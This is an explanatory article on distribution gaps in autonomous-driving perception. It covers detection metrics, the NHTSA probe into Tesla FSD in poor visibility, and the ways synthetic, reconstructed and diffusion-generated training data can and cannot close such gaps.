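# Synthetic data and adversarial augmentation in the training of safety-critical perception systems

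## What is a distribution gap, and why is it dangerous in a perception system?

A perception system is the part of a machine that interprets sensor readings. In a car, it finds the vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings ahead. In an aircraft it may find the runway, and in a hospital it may outline a tumour on a scan. Its core is now usually a neural network trained on a large collection of labelled examples. These networks make more mistakes in conditions that are rare or missing in the training set, so developers add synthetic or altered examples, a practice called *augmentation*. *Synthetic data* are images that a simulator renders, that software reconstructs from earlier recordings, or that a generative model produces. Altered examples are real images with added noise or fog, or with *adversarial patterns*, which are changes computed to make the network fail.

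### What a perception model does, and how engineers score it

A *perception model* is a trained network that turns sensor data into statements about what is there and where. A camera supplies grids of pixel values many times a second. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies a cloud of points, and radar supplies distances and speeds. An object detector outputs a list in which each entry has a box (in the image or in three-dimensional space), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The planning software uses this list to brake and steer, so it cannot brake for a pedestrian who is not on it. Some newer designs produce no list. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes "end-to-end" systems in which one network turns sensor data directly into a driving path. Those networks also learn from recorded examples,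 so they have the same problem.

People or automated tools first mark the correct boxes on each training image. The model then predicts its own boxes, a formula (the loss) measures how far they are from the correct ones, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. With 100,000 images in batches of 16, an epoch takes 6,250 such steps, and training commonly runs for many epochs. If 1,000 of those images show night scenes, twenty epochs show the model the same 1,000 scenes twenty times without adding any new ones.

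Developers measure the result on labelled data held out from training. A predicted box is a *true positive* if it closely overlaps the labelled box around a real object of the same class. A common rule requires the shared area to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A predicted box with no matching object is a *false positive*, and an object with no matching box is a *miss*, or false negative. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the model found, and *precision* is the share of its boxes that match an object. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector outputs 95 boxes, 90 of which match, its recall is 90%, its miss rate is 10% and its precision is about 95%.

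These figures depend on the confidence threshold the developer sets for counting a box. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more pedestrians but raises more false alarms. *Average precision* avoids the need to choose one threshold by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. *Mean average precision* (mAP), the standard detection score, averages that area over all object classes. Some benchmarks also average it over several rules for what counts as a match.

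The public driving dataset nuScenes, which the company nuTonomy recorded in Boston and Singapore, has a score of its own, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). It matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres on the ground. Half of the score is mAP and half reflects how accurately the model describes the objects it did find:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers five average errors: position in metres, size, heading, speed, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is standing or walking. A model with an mAP of 0.40 and errors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 has an NDS of (2.0 + 3.0)/10, or 0.50. The five errors are calculated only for matched objects, so a missed pedestrian lowers the NDS only through mAP. Neither score accounts for danger. Missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead of the car lowers both scores as much as missing one far away on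 the pavement, so researchers have also built metrics that weight errors by the harm they could cause.

### Three kinds of gap

The *training distribution* is the mix of conditions in the training data, meaning how often night, rain, motorways, children and other conditions appear, alone and in combination. The *target distribution* is the mix the system will encounter in use. A *distribution gap* is a difference between the two. The *operational design domain*, a related idea from safety engineering, is the maker's statement of the roads, weather, light and speeds for which the system is intended. It normally leaves out how often each condition occurs, so night driving can be within the domain and still make up only one in a hundred training images.

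To separate the ways data can fall short, let w be the share of pedestrians who appear in a given condition and m the rate at which the model misses them there. The overall miss rate is the sum of w × m over all conditions.

A condition may appear in the data but too rarely, so its w is smaller there than on the road. It then has little influence on training or on the test score, because the loss and the score are both averages over examples.

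A condition may also be absent. Its w in the data is then zero, and if the test images come from the same recordings as the training images, its m is unknown too. The model still produces an output when it first processes images of a sandstorm, often with high confidence, and the test results give no indication of how reliable that output is.

In other cases the training data has many examples of a condition, but the condition now looks different because the sensor or the region has changed. For example, a carmaker may switch to another camera, or a hospital may buy a scanner from another manufacturer. "Pedestrian by day" has the same w, but the images under that label have changed, and m changes with them. Abbaspour and colleagues point to heavy trucks and slow unmanned vehicles, whose perception problems at long range and close up have led to dedicated datasets. Researchers often call this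 kind of difference a "domain gap". Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, defines it as the difference between the distributions of the training and validation datasets, with examples ranging from a slight change in image colours to different buildings and people in another part of the world. Synthetic images can have the same kind of gap, since a rendered street may differ from a photographed one in ways that affect the model's performance.

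The three kinds often occur together. A car sold in a new country may encounter unfamiliar road signs, more snow than in its training data, and an animal that never appeared in that data.

### A worked example: pedestrians by day and at night

Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night. In the developer's data, 1% of pedestrians appear at night, compared with 10% in use.

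On a test set drawn at random from the developer's data, the miss rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 2.3%. On the road it is 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 30%, or 4.8%. The model's daytime and nighttime miss rates are the same in both calculations. The overall rate is 2.5 percentage points higher on the road because night's share is 9 points larger there than in the test set, and the miss rate is 28 points higher at night than by day (0.09 × 28 ≈ 2.5).

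The wrong weights also distort the developer's choices. Suppose the developer has time for only one improvement and could halve either the daytime misses or the night-time misses.

| | Measured miss rate | Miss rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Daytime misses halved | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Night-time misses halved | 2.1% | 3.3% |

Judged by the test score, the daytime improvement wins easily. On the road the night-time one prevents more misses.

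A separate score for night scenes would expose the problem, but night scenes are so rare that the score would be unreliable. A test set of 5,000 pedestrians would include about 50 at night. If the detector missed 15 of them, the true night-time miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. A random draw will not cover different scenarios and operational design domains, so Abbaspour and colleagues describe test sets that developers construct to cover them.

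The distribution gap may account for only part of the 30%, and more data can remove only that part. Hagn found that factors such as distance, occlusion and a pedestrian's contrast with the background strongly influence whether a detector finds the person. Darkness lowers contrast, so some pedestrians would remain hard to detect however many night scenes the training set held.

The example also understates the danger because misses usually come in runs. A car's camera takes many images of the same pedestrian, and one missed frame seldom matters. If each frame had an independent 30% risk of a miss, ten misses in a row would happen about six times in a million. But the cause of a miss, such as darkness, fog or a low sun, usually persists from one frame to the next, which makes long runs more likely. Every car with the same software is also likely to fail in the same place under the same light.

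### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating poor-visibility crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024. FSD steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

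NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered four reported crashes and an estimated 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. The suspected defect was that the system's controls failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. When NHTSA (2026) closed this first stage of the investigation, its summary, which has the same title and is dated 18 March 2026, described the defect more specifically as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. By then there were nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023 whose victim was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed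 more crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

On the same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis that covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must complete this analysis before it can pursue a recall. Tesla had started work on an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

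Missing training data may explain this, but the agency has not found that it does. Its questions to Tesla, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), leave room for at least three explanations. The first is a gap in the data. In request 15, the agency asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets behind two versions of the visibility failsafe, and for the number of examples in each that show fog, glare or airborne dust. The second is the sensor. The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and it also asks about an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us". If glare has wiped the vehicle ahead out of the image, more training examples cannot recover it, though they could still teach a model to detect when the camera is blinded. The third is a trade-off in tuning. The agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce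 false braking in poor visibility, and how that affected the rate of missed detections.

The case also shows how hard it can be to learn the target distribution. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Without a reliable count of crashes in fog, a developer will struggle to decide how much fog the training data should contain.

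The latest official step on the public record appears to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (6 August 2026), in which the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its 24 requests. The request about training data kept its deadline of 12 August. No outcome seems to have been published as of early December 2026.

### Ways to fill a gap

Developers can fill gaps in ordinary conditions, such as night or rain, by recording more data. Abbaspour and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem, in which the developer seeks to cover the required conditions in as few driven kilometres as possible. Rare events are much harder to collect. If a situation arises once in 100,000 kilometres, recording a thousand examples takes about 100 million kilometres of driving. The events that matter most are accidents and near-accidents, which Hagn notes that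 test drives cannot capture easily or safely. For example, a developer cannot safely have a child run in front of a moving car at night to record it.

Companies with large fleets can wait for such events to happen. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026. In what they call a data flywheel, the developer finds mispredictions from the road, has them relabelled, retrains the model and redeploys it. The method is powerful, but it captures a dangerous example only after people have been exposed to the danger, and only if something flags the error. If the model misses a pedestrian who steps back in time, the data may contain no trace of the mistake.

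The other remedies create the missing examples. Synthetic data can show dangerous scenes without putting anyone at risk, and the simulator supplies the correct labels along with the image. One such dataset, Adver-City, recreates hazardous road layouts from real accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Corruptions are easier to produce, since they degrade a real image with sensor noise, blur, simulated weather or compression. For adversarial patterns, an algorithm searches for the change to an image that makes this particular model fail, and the developer trains on the result.

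## How are synthetic and reconstructed training images made?

Training examples need both images and labels, and developers mainly use four methods to make them. They render scenes from 3D models in a simulator, rebuild recorded streets as 3D models and render them from a virtual camera, have a generative model create an image to fit a given layout, or insert new objects into real video. Simulators produce exact labels but less realistic images, while generative models can produce realistic images with wrong labels.

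### Simulator rendering and domain randomisation

A simulator stores a street as a set of 3D models of roads, buildings, vehicles and people, each with a shape, material and position. The renderer calculates each pixel's colour from the surface the camera would see there and the light falling on it. Preparing the scene takes most of the labour. In *Cosmos Transfer 2.5 Sim2Real for Simulator Videos*, a tutorial that the chip company NVIDIA published in October 2025, Ji and Jin describe the work behind one scenario, a car driving the wrong way through a city junction. Someone has to build or adapt the road map, place each vehicle and plan its path, script the wrong-way driving, calibrate the cameras, and adjust light and weather for every variation.

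The labels come from the same scene file. A pedestrian H metres tall and Z metres away appears f × H / Z pixels high in the image from a camera with a focal length of f pixels. With f = 1,000, a 1.8-metre person 20 metres away is 90 pixels high. The simulator projects the corners of each object's 3D box in this way and supplies the distance and class of every pixel. The developer still needs a rule for labelling hidden objects, because the scene file lists a pedestrian even when a parked van hides all but one shoe.

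The errors are mostly in the picture. Rendered surfaces tend to be too clean, the light too simple, and the crowd may consist of a few dozen figures used over and over. A detector can then learn cues that exist only in the renderer, such as an unusually sharp outline around each person. *Domain randomisation* is a way to make such cues useless. The developer draws textures, colours, lamps and camera settings at random for each image, often far outside the realistic range. Training then minimises the average, over scenes s and random appearances a, of

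loss(model(render(s, a)), label(s))

The label depends only on the scene s, and the appearance a carries no information about it, so the model has to rely on what stays constant, chiefly shape and arrangement. If the random range is wide enough, a real photograph may be no more unusual to the model than another random variant. However, the model also learns to ignore any cue that is randomised in training, even one that would help on the road, such as the red of a brake light. Random textures also leave the layout unchanged, so a thousand colour schemes for one junction give the model no examples of other junctions.

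### Neural reconstruction of recorded drives

Reconstruction takes its shapes and colours from a real drive. Software fits a 3D model to the recorded images, then uses a virtual camera to render new images from it.

A *neural radiance field* is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the software samples points along the line of sight. A point with density d, at a spacing of s from the next, has an opacity of α = 1 − exp(−d × s). The colour of the pixel is

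C = Σ αᵢ cᵢ × Π (1 − αⱼ)

where cᵢ is the colour at point i, and the product runs over all points j in front of it and gives the share of light they let through. The software compares C with the pixel that the real camera recorded, adjusts the network to shrink the difference, and repeats this for millions of pixels. Huang, Azfar and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Sim*, note that evaluating the network at so many points is too slow for closed-loop simulation, in which each image has to respond to what the car has just done.

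*3D Gaussian splatting* keeps the formula for C but replaces the network with an explicit list of soft ellipsoids. Each has a centre μ, an opacity, a colour that can change with the viewing direction, and a shape matrix V:

G(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − μ)), with V = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ

S sets the lengths of each ellipsoid's three axes and R rotates them. The renderer projects every ellipsoid onto the image as a soft ellipse and blends the ellipses from front to back. If the nearest ellipse has an opacity of 0.6 at some pixel and the next has 0.5, they supply 60% and 20% of the colour, and whatever lies behind them supplies the last 20%. The software can compute how each ellipsoid should move, stretch or change colour to bring the rendered image closer to the recorded one. Huang and colleagues start from lidar points and points triangulated across the camera images, then run 50,000 rounds of fitting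 per scene on a single graphics card. They can then render about 28 frames a second.

A car that moves during the recording would smear across a static model. The software therefore runs a detector to find and track each moving object. It represents each object as a cluster of ellipsoids in the object's own coordinates, with a rotation and position for each moment. Modeling each object separately also makes the scene editable. Huang and colleagues shifted one car into the next lane, turned another by 15 degrees, and copied a vehicle two car lengths ahead. They also treat each ellipsoid as a particle with mass to simulate a collision and its aftermath.

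The labels carry over from the recording, and when a developer moves a car, its bounding box rotates and shifts with it. Mistakes carry over too, so a vehicle that the tracker missed becomes a blur in the reconstructed background. Lighting can also be wrong, because the collision simulation keeps colours and opacities fixed, and a car that spins round keeps the shading it had in the recording.

The fitting assumes that all the images show one scene, in which things at most move about as rigid bodies. Three things common on roads break that assumption:

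- A pedestrian changes shape with every step. One position and one rotation per moment describe a car well but cannot describe a swinging leg. More flexible body models exist, but they have more to fit from very little evidence, since a person 40 metres away is only about 45 pixels high in the example camera.
- Spray from a lorry is half transparent and different in each frame. No fixed set of ellipsoids matches it from all cameras and moments, so the fit tends to average it away or leave coloured blobs hanging over the road.
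- Lens flare arises inside the camera. It has no location in the street, and it moves when the camera turns. The optimiser can reproduce it only by placing false bright objects in the air, and these look wrong from any other viewpoint.

The last two occur in poor visibility, the condition for which developers most need examples. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* that reconstruction also cannot supply weather that nobody recorded, because its output stays tied to the original observations. Errors also grow as the virtual camera moves farther from the recorded path.

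### Diffusion models that follow a layout

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software compresses an image into a smaller array z₀, picks a noise level t, and mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = √ā_t × z₀ + √(1 − ā_t) × ε

Here ā_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. The network is trained to predict ε from z_t, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, subtracts the predicted noise in many small steps, and decompresses the result.

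A text prompt can set the weather but cannot place a cyclist at an exact pixel position. *ControlNet* adds that control through a second network branch, which takes a control image as input, such as a map of depths, edges or boxes, and feeds its output into the diffusion model at every denoising step. Ren and colleagues at NVIDIA first trained a video model on about 20,000 hours of driving, then froze it and trained only the control branches on a labeled subset of the data.

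Their pipeline starts from the labels of a real drive. The software places the 3D boxes, lane lines, kerbs, poles, crossings, signs and traffic lights in an empty 3D space and renders a video of them through a virtual copy of the car's camera. A language model rewrites the scene's caption for seven conditions (sunny, rainy, snowy, foggy, morning, golden hour and night), and the diffusion model generates a video for each, using the rendered video as its control input. Another model extends the front view to the side and rear cameras. Finally, a vision-language model screens the clips for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and similar faults, which led to 3% being discarded. The remaining clips keep the original boxes as their labels.

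Other generators take different inputs. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British company Wayve, accepts the country, time of day, weather, number and type of lanes, the car's own speed, and the position, heading and size of each road user. Ji and Jin give a diffusion model depth, edge or class maps from a simulator, and the model redraws the rendered scene to look like a photograph.

*AutoAWG* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restyles real driving video into bad weather and compares three kinds of control map, which differ in how tightly they constrain the result. A depth map lets the model change the weather strongly but loses detail. A line drawing preserves everything down to the bark of the trees, so it also keeps the look of the original day. *AutoAWG* therefore uses line drawings only for vehicles, pedestrians and signs, along with a coarser sketch with the sky removed and a depth map of the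 whole frame.

### Inserting objects into real video: Dream4Drive

Object insertion adds something rare to a real recording and leaves most of the recording unchanged. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Dream4Drive, which was built on the nuScenes dataset.

1. A language model that can process video goes through the 700 training scenes and looks for a clear straight path in front of, behind or beside the car. It proposes a starting position for a new object. A person checks the seven scenes that the researchers use.
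2. Another set of models builds the object. One cuts a vehicle or pedestrian out of a dataset image, the next draws it from other angles, and a third turns these views into a 3D mesh.
3. The software places the mesh in the scene frame by frame and renders it for each of the car's six cameras, using their known positions and lenses. This gives an image of the object and a mask of the pixels it covers.
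4. From the original video the software computes maps of depth, surface direction and edges for the background.
5. A diffusion model takes these five inputs and draws the finished video, including the shadows and reflections that a pasted object would lack.

Zeng and colleagues combined seven scenes with ten object types and used six labelled frames per video, which gave 420 samples. They report that this took 2.7 hours of computing and about five minutes of human work. The labels are the original boxes plus a box for the new object, which the software positioned automatically. Detection then improved slightly, though how much of such a gain remains depends on the comparison.

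Inserting an object introduces its own errors. The object may hide real vehicles whose labels remain in place, and Zeng and colleagues suspect this is why objects inserted close to the car helped least. They also have no automatic way to keep the object's path on the road and clear of other people. The last step redraws the object, which can shift it slightly. In longer training runs, detectors estimated headings slightly better when trained on objects that were simply pasted in than on redrawn ones, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the pasted objects' perfect alignment with their boxes.

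### When the generator does not draw what the label describes

A simulator produces an image and its label from the same file, whereas a diffusion model is given the label and may generate an image that doesn't match it. In *Visual Prototype Conditioned Focal Region Generation for UAV-Based Object Detection*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three faults in generated drone images: the model leaves out an object, adds one that wasn't requested, or puts one in the wrong place. Small objects are affected most. Each fault trains the detector to make mistakes. An empty box labelled "pedestrian" teaches it to report people where there are none, and an unlabelled pedestrian teaches it to treat a person as background.

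*Bounding Box-Guided Diffusion for Synthesizing Industrial Images and Segmentation Map* (2025) measures the problem directly in images of product defects, using the share of boxes in which the generator drew nothing and the number of defect pixels outside the box. For driving scenes, researchers usually test for it indirectly by regenerating a validation set from its labels and running a detector trained on real images over the regenerated images.

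| Test | mAP on real frames | mAP on generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive-V2, tested by Hu and colleagues | 35.5 | 18.2 |
| AutoAWG, tested by Hu and colleagues | 35.5 | 33.8 |
| Dream4Drive, tested by Zeng and colleagues | 36.1 | 24.4 |

Only the first two rows are comparable, because detectors and image sizes differ elsewhere in the table. MagicDrive-V2 is an earlier generator that works from boxes and road maps, while AutoAWG traces outlines from the real video, and this tighter control shows in the results. Zeng and colleagues describe their result as 82% of real performance and as evidence of precise control. The figure is 82% for NDS but 68% for mAP, which makes up half of NDS and is the only part of it that counts missed objects.

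A fall in the score can mean that objects are missing or misplaced, or only that they look unfamiliar to the detector, and these tests do not separate the two. A small fall can also hide missing objects. On the night frames, AutoAWG lowers mAP only from 18.0 to 16.5, but a detector that scores 18.0 on real night frames finds few of the objects in them. If the generator left out objects that the detector never finds, the score would not change.

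The same blind spot affects the repairs. Li and colleagues run a detector over each generated image, delete labels that match no detection, and use confident extra detections to correct the rest. *ReCon* (2025) makes the comparison during generation and adds fresh noise to the regions that do not match, so that the model redraws them. Suppose a generator leaves out 100 of 1,000 night-time pedestrians, and the checking detector misses 30% of those it did draw. Deleting every unmatched label removes the 100 false ones, but also the labels of 270 pedestrians who are in the images. The retrained model then learns to ignore the people that the old one missed. Discarding the whole image avoids this but loses the hardest examples.

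Human checks are slower but do not share the detector's weakness. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a detector draws boxes on generated vehicle images and people correct them by eye. The researchers also discard images with invented vehicles, distorted outlines or two objects fused into one.

Automatic filters for image quality are a poor substitute for checking labels. In *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026) used a diffusion model to repaint objects inside real images and kept the original labels. Their filter rejected edits that spilled out of the mask, left a visible seam or changed too few pixels. It did not check whether the labeled object was still in the box, and filtering helped the detector in only 7 of 18 comparisons. Standard image-realism scores were also weakly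 related to the detector's results, with correlations between −0.41 and 0.32 across the same 18 overlapping cases.

An older type of generator can be the better choice when position matters most. In *Bootstrapping Corner Cases*, a 2025 study of systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, diffusion models added convincing aircraft to images of the sky, but the bounding boxes derived from them had limited accuracy. Pix2Pix, an image-to-image network from 2016, got the colours wrong but put each aircraft exactly where the mask was.

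### Lidar and radar

A simulator produces lidar data by sending a virtual ray along each laser beam and recording the distance to the first surface it hits. It drops some returns from dark, wet or distant surfaces. Generative models usually work on a *range map*, an image with one row per beam, one column per direction around the car, and distances as pixel values. A point (x, y, z) lies at distance r = √(x² + y² + z²), elevation arcsin(z/r) and azimuth arctan(y/x), with the quadrant determined by the signs of x and y.

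Synthetic lidar scans have to reflect the details of the sensor. Ren and colleagues model a lidar with 128 beams, packed densely near the horizon and sparsely above and below. One turn takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres. Recorded point clouds usually have this motion corrected, so the software has to restore it before assigning each point to the right pixel. When Ren and colleagues left out the beam layout, false pixels appeared. Given a rainy prompt, their model generates scans with fewer returns, as happens in real rain. The scan also has to agree with the camera images. According to the survey by Zeng and Dong (2026), *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, some generators therefore decode both from one shared bird's-eye representation.

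Radar is harder to simulate because the strength of an echo depends on the material, shape and angle of the surface, and waves that bounce off a guard rail can produce a "ghost" vehicle where none exists. A simulator has to trace these indirect paths and compute the frequency shift used to measure speed. For a 77-gigahertz radar and a car approaching at 20 metres per second, the shift is about 10 kilohertz.

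### What driving developers were doing in 2026

Several driving companies now run *world models*, which generate the next moments of a scene in response to the car's actions. Most of what the companies have published describes using these models for testing rather than for training perception models.

Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced its World Model on 6 February (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). The model builds on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it with driving commands, road layouts or text, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. It can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded, but it has to infer the lidar data because a dashcam doesn't measure distance.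 Waymo says the simulations prepare its driving software for rare events and provide a more rigorous safety benchmark. It does not say whether the images train its perception model. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

Baidu presented a similar system on 3 November. According to Sia (2026), in *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*, the company already uses it to test and validate its robotaxis and says it can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres a day. The usefulness of those kilometres depends on how closely the simulated scenes match the road. Wayve's newer model, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2. Autonomous Vehicle International likewise describes it as a tool for evaluation, including on "what-if" versions of dangerous scenes.

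NVIDIA (2026), which sells the hardware and gives away many of the models, does aim to produce training data. Its Cosmos Data Factory, described in November, lets a coding agent assemble and run the whole process from a short prompt, and driving scenarios are one of its five listed uses. Ji and Jin report that the dangerous manoeuvre in the repainted wrong-way scene survived in all 18 variations of light, weather and road surface, and that the bounding boxes still fitted to the pixel. This is thin evidence on labels, because all 18 variations come from a single scenario and Ji and Jin give no error figures. They also mention that the fog version hides distant objects, whose boxes would remain in the labels unless someone removed them.

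Measured results come from research papers, some of them by researchers in the same industry. Researchers at the carmaker Xiaomi worked on both Dream4Drive and AutoAWG, and NVIDIA tested its own 2025 pipeline on lane and object detection. Those experiments used clips of a few seconds. In longer simulations, small errors accumulate from frame to frame, and Zeng and Dong list drift and hallucinated content among the unsolved problems of driving world models.

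## When can synthetic data close a gap in principle?

A generator can produce any number of foggy streets. Training on them reduces errors in real fog only if the images carry correct information about fog that the recorded data lack. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, state this as a formal problem. A developer holds a base dataset drawn from a distribution P, but the model will have to work on a target distribution Q. The developer builds a generator from some *augmentation source*, which may be the base dataset itself, another dataset, a pretrained model or expert knowledge. Training on the base data alone gives a model θ_base, and training on the base and synthetic data together gives θ_aug. If L_Q(θ) is the average error of model θ on examples from Q, augmentation succeeds when

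L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base)

Under this definition, synthetic data succeeds if and only if it lowers the error on Q, however realistic it looks. Lowering the error on P does not count, because P may contain too few night scenes, as in the earlier pedestrian example.

### Where new information can come from

The main condition Kulynych and colleagues set is that the augmentation source must contain information about Q that the base data lack. Augmentation from a generator trained only on the base data, which they call *bootstrapped augmentation*, does not meet this condition. If the base data contain no sandstorms, the generator has no examples of how dust scatters headlights.

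A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this precise. Let X be the facts about the world that matter, D the recorded dataset, and Z anything computed from D, including generated images. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Generators also use random numbers, but *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that these add nothing, because they are unrelated to X. A million generated images hold no more information about sandstorms than the recordings behind them.

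Bootstrapped augmentation can still help, because training rarely extracts all the information in the data. Extra samples can keep a model from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes this as trading variance for bias, since more samples remove the sampling noise but leave the error caused by the generator's bias and its finite training set.

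Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, tested how much this is worth. They trained four kinds of generator on each of six image datasets, two of them medical, and then trained four kinds of classifier on the real and generated images together. Accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others. The gain can never exceed the amount by which the real-only classifier's error lies above the best that its type of model could achieve, so a classifier already near that limit has little to win. Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and flipping, reached most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps. (Flipping does bring in a little outside knowledge, since the developer knows that a mirrored car is still a car.)

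Sources outside the base data can add much more, and each has its own way of going wrong.

| Source | What it can add | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics in a simulator | How fog dims objects with distance | A wrong model of the fog or the camera |
| Maps and accident reports | Road layouts and dangerous situations | No information about how the scene looks |
| Other datasets and pretrained generators | Snow or animals recorded elsewhere | Other cameras, countries or labelling rules |
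| Unlabelled target images | The right places through the right sensor | No labels, and rare objects may still be missing |

Kulynych and colleagues take their example of success from medicine, where Ktena and colleagues trained a generator on data that included unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier would be used.

An outside source may also be large but unsuited to the task. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared two sets of 60,000 synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One set came from Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model, and the other from EDM, a diffusion model whose images were closer to the real ones. Classifiers trained on the Stable Diffusion images did worse on real photographs, and frogs, birds and cats were among the worst-affected classes.

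### A bound on the harm from a poor generator

Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, treat augmentation as mixing two distributions:

P_α = (1 − α)P + αP_G

Here P_G is the distribution of generated examples and α is their share of the training data. Write R_P(f) for the *risk* of a model f on P, meaning its average loss. The average over a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so

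R_Pα(f) − R_P(f) = α × [R_PG(f) − R_P(f)]

To limit the bracket, Abeykoon and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. Their theorem is

|R_Pα(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ α × L × Σ π_y ε_y

where π_y is the frequency of class y and ε_y is the distance between its real and generated examples. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the input. If α is 0.2, L is 0.5 and the average ε is 0.1, the risk shifts by at most 0.01. Doubling either the synthetic share or the generator's error doubles this limit.

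The theorem assumes a bounded loss and a finite L. For neural networks, L can be enormous because an adversarial pattern changes the output drastically while barely changing the image. A score that counts only hits and misses has no finite L, because it jumps from 0 to 1. The theorem also assumes that the generated data has the same class frequencies as the real data, but developers often use augmentation to raise the share of a rare class.

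A larger limitation is that Q appears nowhere. A generator that copied P perfectly would have ε = 0 and add nothing about fog. One that drew accurate fog would differ from a fog-free P and get a large ε. If P, P_G and Q share the same class frequencies, the same reasoning can be applied to Q:

|R_Pα(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ L × [(1 − α) × W(P, Q) + α × W(P_G, Q)]

with W as the class-weighted Wasserstein distance. This limit shrinks when the generated examples lie closer to Q than the recorded ones do. It still does not prove that the retrained model makes fewer errors on Q, and estimating W(P_G, Q) takes data from Q.

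Experiments by Abeykoon and colleagues show that the distance between synthetic and real data can be a poor guide to how useful the synthetic data is for training. They used tables of numbers rather than images and scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages over classes. On credit-card data, a better generator cut the Wasserstein distance from about 27,400 to 3,700, but classifiers trained with either generator scored about 0.67 at α = 0.5. On forest data at α = 0.25, the classifier scored 0.741 with the closer generator and 0.755 with the other, compared with 0.773 using real data alone. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the results don't support choosing a generator by distance alone.

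The share of synthetic data matters too. According to *Beyond Real Data* (2025), theory predicts that when real data are scarce, test error first falls as the synthetic share grows, then rises as the mismatch between synthetic and real data outweighs the benefit. The best share depends on the distance between the two data distributions.

### Why reweighting helps with rare conditions only

When a condition is rare in the data but present, a developer can correct its frequency without generating anything. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example x by

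w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q(x) and p(x) are its probabilities under Q and P. The weighted average over P then equals the average over Q, provided that the same image would get the same label in both. In the pedestrian example, night's share is 1% in the data and 10% on the road, so each night-time pedestrian gets a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10 and each daytime one 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91. Applied to the miss rates of 30% and 2%, these weights turn the 2.3% measured on the developer's data into the 4.8% found on the road.

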